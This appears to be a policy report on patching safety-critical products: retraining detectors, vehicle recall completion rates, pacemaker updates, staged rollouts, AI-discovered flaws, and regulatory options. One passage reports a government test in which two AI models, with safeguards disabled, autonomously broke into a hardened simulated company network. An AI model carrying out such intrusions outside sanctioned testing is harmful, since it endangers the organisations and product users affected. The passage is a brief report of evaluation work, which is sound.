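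Retraining also invalidates part of the safety case, because every test result for the old detector applies to parameters that have since been replaced. How much of the rest still holds depends on the design. If a laser scanner can stop a warehouse robot whatever the detector reports, the engineers' argument about the scanner still holds, and they mainly have to retest the detector. If a car's planning software uses the detector's scores in a dozen places, they may have to recheck the whole argument. Tukur and colleagues list "undeclared consumers" among the debts, meaning other parts of a system that rely on a model's output without anyone having recorded the dependence. In Waymo's similar school-bus problem, a new prediction method disrupted an older feature for making way.

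Anderson expected that monthly software updates would lead engineers to maintain the safety case in real time. If a full check takes three months and the company releases a new model every month, three versions will be in testing at once, and each of the later two will build on a version not yet approved. The company has to release models less often or find a way to check only what has changed.

### How long fixes take to arrive

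The best figures come from American vehicle recalls. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022, and its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a figure for newer vehicles. Neither gives a separate rate for recalls fixed by remote update. GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) reports that, according to officials, these recalls have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do very little. The only number comes from AutoSoftToday, a website that tracks car-software recalls and does not explain how it calculated the rate. The last row of the table shows AutoSoftToday's figure, and the other rows show NHTSA's.

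| Recalled vehicles | Share remedied |
|---|---|
| All vehicles from major manufacturers, after five quarters | 61% |
| Vehicles up to three years old | About 87% |
| Vehicles whose owners heard of a remedy within 60 days | About 80% |
| Vehicles with no remedy until a year after the recall filing | About 50% |
| Vehicles that received a remote update | 95% or more |

Late remedies explain only part of the drop from 80 to 50 percent. The period includes the huge Takata airbag recalls, which involved many old cars and a shortage of parts. Completion rates are much lower for older cars, and in some recalls that included cars from 2006 or earlier, fewer than one vehicle in five got the repair. Remote updates may also look more effective than they are, because the cars that can receive them tend to be new, and new cars have high completion rates anyway.

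Even so, remote updates avoid the main obstacles to getting cars repaired. According to NHTSA, one manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. At a November 2026 conference on recalls, the agency said about four in ten owners gave inconvenience as a main reason for not getting a repair (网通社, *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径*, 2026). In 2024, Tesla fixed a tyre-pressure warning on about 700,000 cars before it sent the formal notices. Waymo's construction-zone update of June 2026 took 13 days to install, while the Jeep recall took about nine months to reach three quarters of the vehicles.

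Many cars with faulty software still have to go to a workshop. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) counts 232 American software recalls in 2025, covering nearly 18 million vehicles. If that count is comparable with NHTSA's figure of 4.4 million vehicles with at least partly wireless remedies, only about a quarter of the recalled vehicles could get the fix remotely. For older cars, recall notices from state vehicle offices may help more than new technology. NHTSA's head says such notices sometimes double or triple the repair rate. On 5 November the agency announced that it is offering states $1.5 million to improve recall notices (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*).

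Medical devices can take even longer to update. In August 2016 an investment firm published vulnerabilities in St Jude Medical's pacemakers after betting that the company's shares would fall. The FDA approved new software a year later, and its August 2017 safety communication covered about 465,000 devices in the United States. Each patient had to visit a clinic to get the update. Factories often save updates for a planned shutdown, which may be months away. Makers of industrial equipment don't file public completion reports as American carmakers do, so outsiders can't tell how long most machines stay vulnerable.

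### When the update causes the failure

Updates fail often enough to justify some of the safety engineers' caution. AutoSoftToday puts the 2025 "rework" rate for software recalls, where the manufacturer's first fix was inadequate, at 13.4 percent, or about 31 of the 232. This rate covers only recalls, so it doesn't show how often updates in general go wrong. It also provides little evidence about updates that repaired one fault and caused another.

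The pacemaker update came with unusually precise estimates. From earlier updates, the manufacturer expected 0.161 percent of devices to fall back to their old software and 0.003 percent to stop working completely. If all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, the second figure would have meant:

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 devices

The FDA approved the update even though nobody had reported an attack on a patient. For patients who depended on the pacemaker, it advised doctors to install the update where temporary pacing was available, in case the update failed. The owner of a car that updates itself overnight cannot prepare for a failure in this way.

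A manufacturer can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small group of cars first. If the update causes a fault in one car in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 cars has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a group of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. The other cars remain exposed to the original flaw while the company waits, and attackers can compare the new software with the old to see what the update fixed.

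Remote updates will probably also lead regulators to demand more fixes. Leverett and colleagues argue that once a fix costs millions of dollars instead of billions, regulators should require it for hazards that do only millions in damage. This makes sense for each hazard on its own, but each update adds risk. If each monthly update had a 1 percent chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²).

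### What AI changed in 2026

Manufacturers have less time to fix flaws than they did a year ago, because AI now finds serious ones in widely used code. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) says security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attacks had succeeded on a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but it found no mass exploitation.

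A hospital can't shut down its infusion pumps for an afternoon to install a patch, the way a website's owner can take the site offline. If a product's control page runs on PHP, the product's owner also has to wait for the manufacturer to test the new PHP version with the rest of the product.

Rushing out updates can also cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were linked. But the director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The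 grounded flights show that a network fault can disrupt physical systems, but officials did not blame patching for them.

AI can also carry out the attack. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost of a run by the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

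The test involved a company network, not a car or a pump. But manufacturers send remote updates from such networks, and an intruder who could sign and distribute an update might reach every product at once. The result also weakens Fiat Chrysler's argument that the Jeep attack had taken experts a long time, because an attacker may soon need neither the expertise nor the time.

None of these events involved a learned component, so AI has so far put most of the new pressure on ordinary code. Manufacturers can use the same models to find their own flaws first and draft patches, but that doesn't shorten a track test or bring forward a factory's next shutdown. If a company ships its code and its detector as one release, an urgent patch for the code may also have to wait until engineers finish testing the detector.

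### Choosing between the responses

Separating security updates from functional ones can shorten that delay, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires it where technically feasible. A small patch is quicker to test, and owners needn't accept new features to get it. But the manufacturer then has to support more versions. If owners can independently accept or refuse ten optional features, there are 1,024 combinations in which a patch might cause problems. The two kinds of update are also hard to separate when the flaw is in the detector itself, because retraining it changes how it recognises ordinary signs. And a company could label a change in driving behaviour a security update to avoid a closer review.

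For retrained models, approving types of change in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans, makes more sense than sending carmakers back to the authority, as UN Regulation 156 can. Advance approval requires the manufacturer to design tests, and the regulator to judge them, at the start. The fix for a new attack may still fall outside the plan, in which case the company needs a full review just when it is in a hurry. The tests can also become outdated. A detector could keep passing tests based on attacks from 2026 long after attackers had changed their methods, so the plan should require the manufacturer to add new attacks to the tests and let the regulator see the results.

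Temporary operating limits are faster than either. Waymo introduced its flood restrictions on the day of the incident. But limits make products less useful to customers, because a robot at half speed moves fewer pallets and a taxi that avoids freeways takes longer. A limit can also create a different danger. If a hospital disconnects its pumps from the network to keep out attackers, nurses may have to enter doses by hand, and some will make mistakes. Companies may also be tempted to leave a limit in place when it costs them little, and never finish the repair. The regulator should set an end date, after which the company must either supply a remedy or justify making the limit permanent.

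Without mandatory support periods, there may be nobody left to write fixes, though the periods don't make any single fix faster. Buyers will pay for the stored data, rigs and staff through higher prices. Leverett and colleagues suggest recovering part of the cost through spare parts. In 2017, a wing mirror with a lane-keeping camera cost about $1,000 to replace, against $100 for an ordinary motorized one, so its maker has a reason to keep the software working. This would help less with parts that rarely break. Support may also end early if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and people will go on using the product after the support period ends.

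A sensible response to a dangerous flaw is to limit the product's use on the first day, patch any faulty code within days, and replace the model once the new one has passed tests agreed in advance. This works only if the manufacturer can still build the model. A regulator could check this once a year by asking the manufacturer to retrain an old detector from its stored data and run the new version on the original hardware. A company that can't do this for a five-year-old product is unlikely to manage it for a 15-year-old one.
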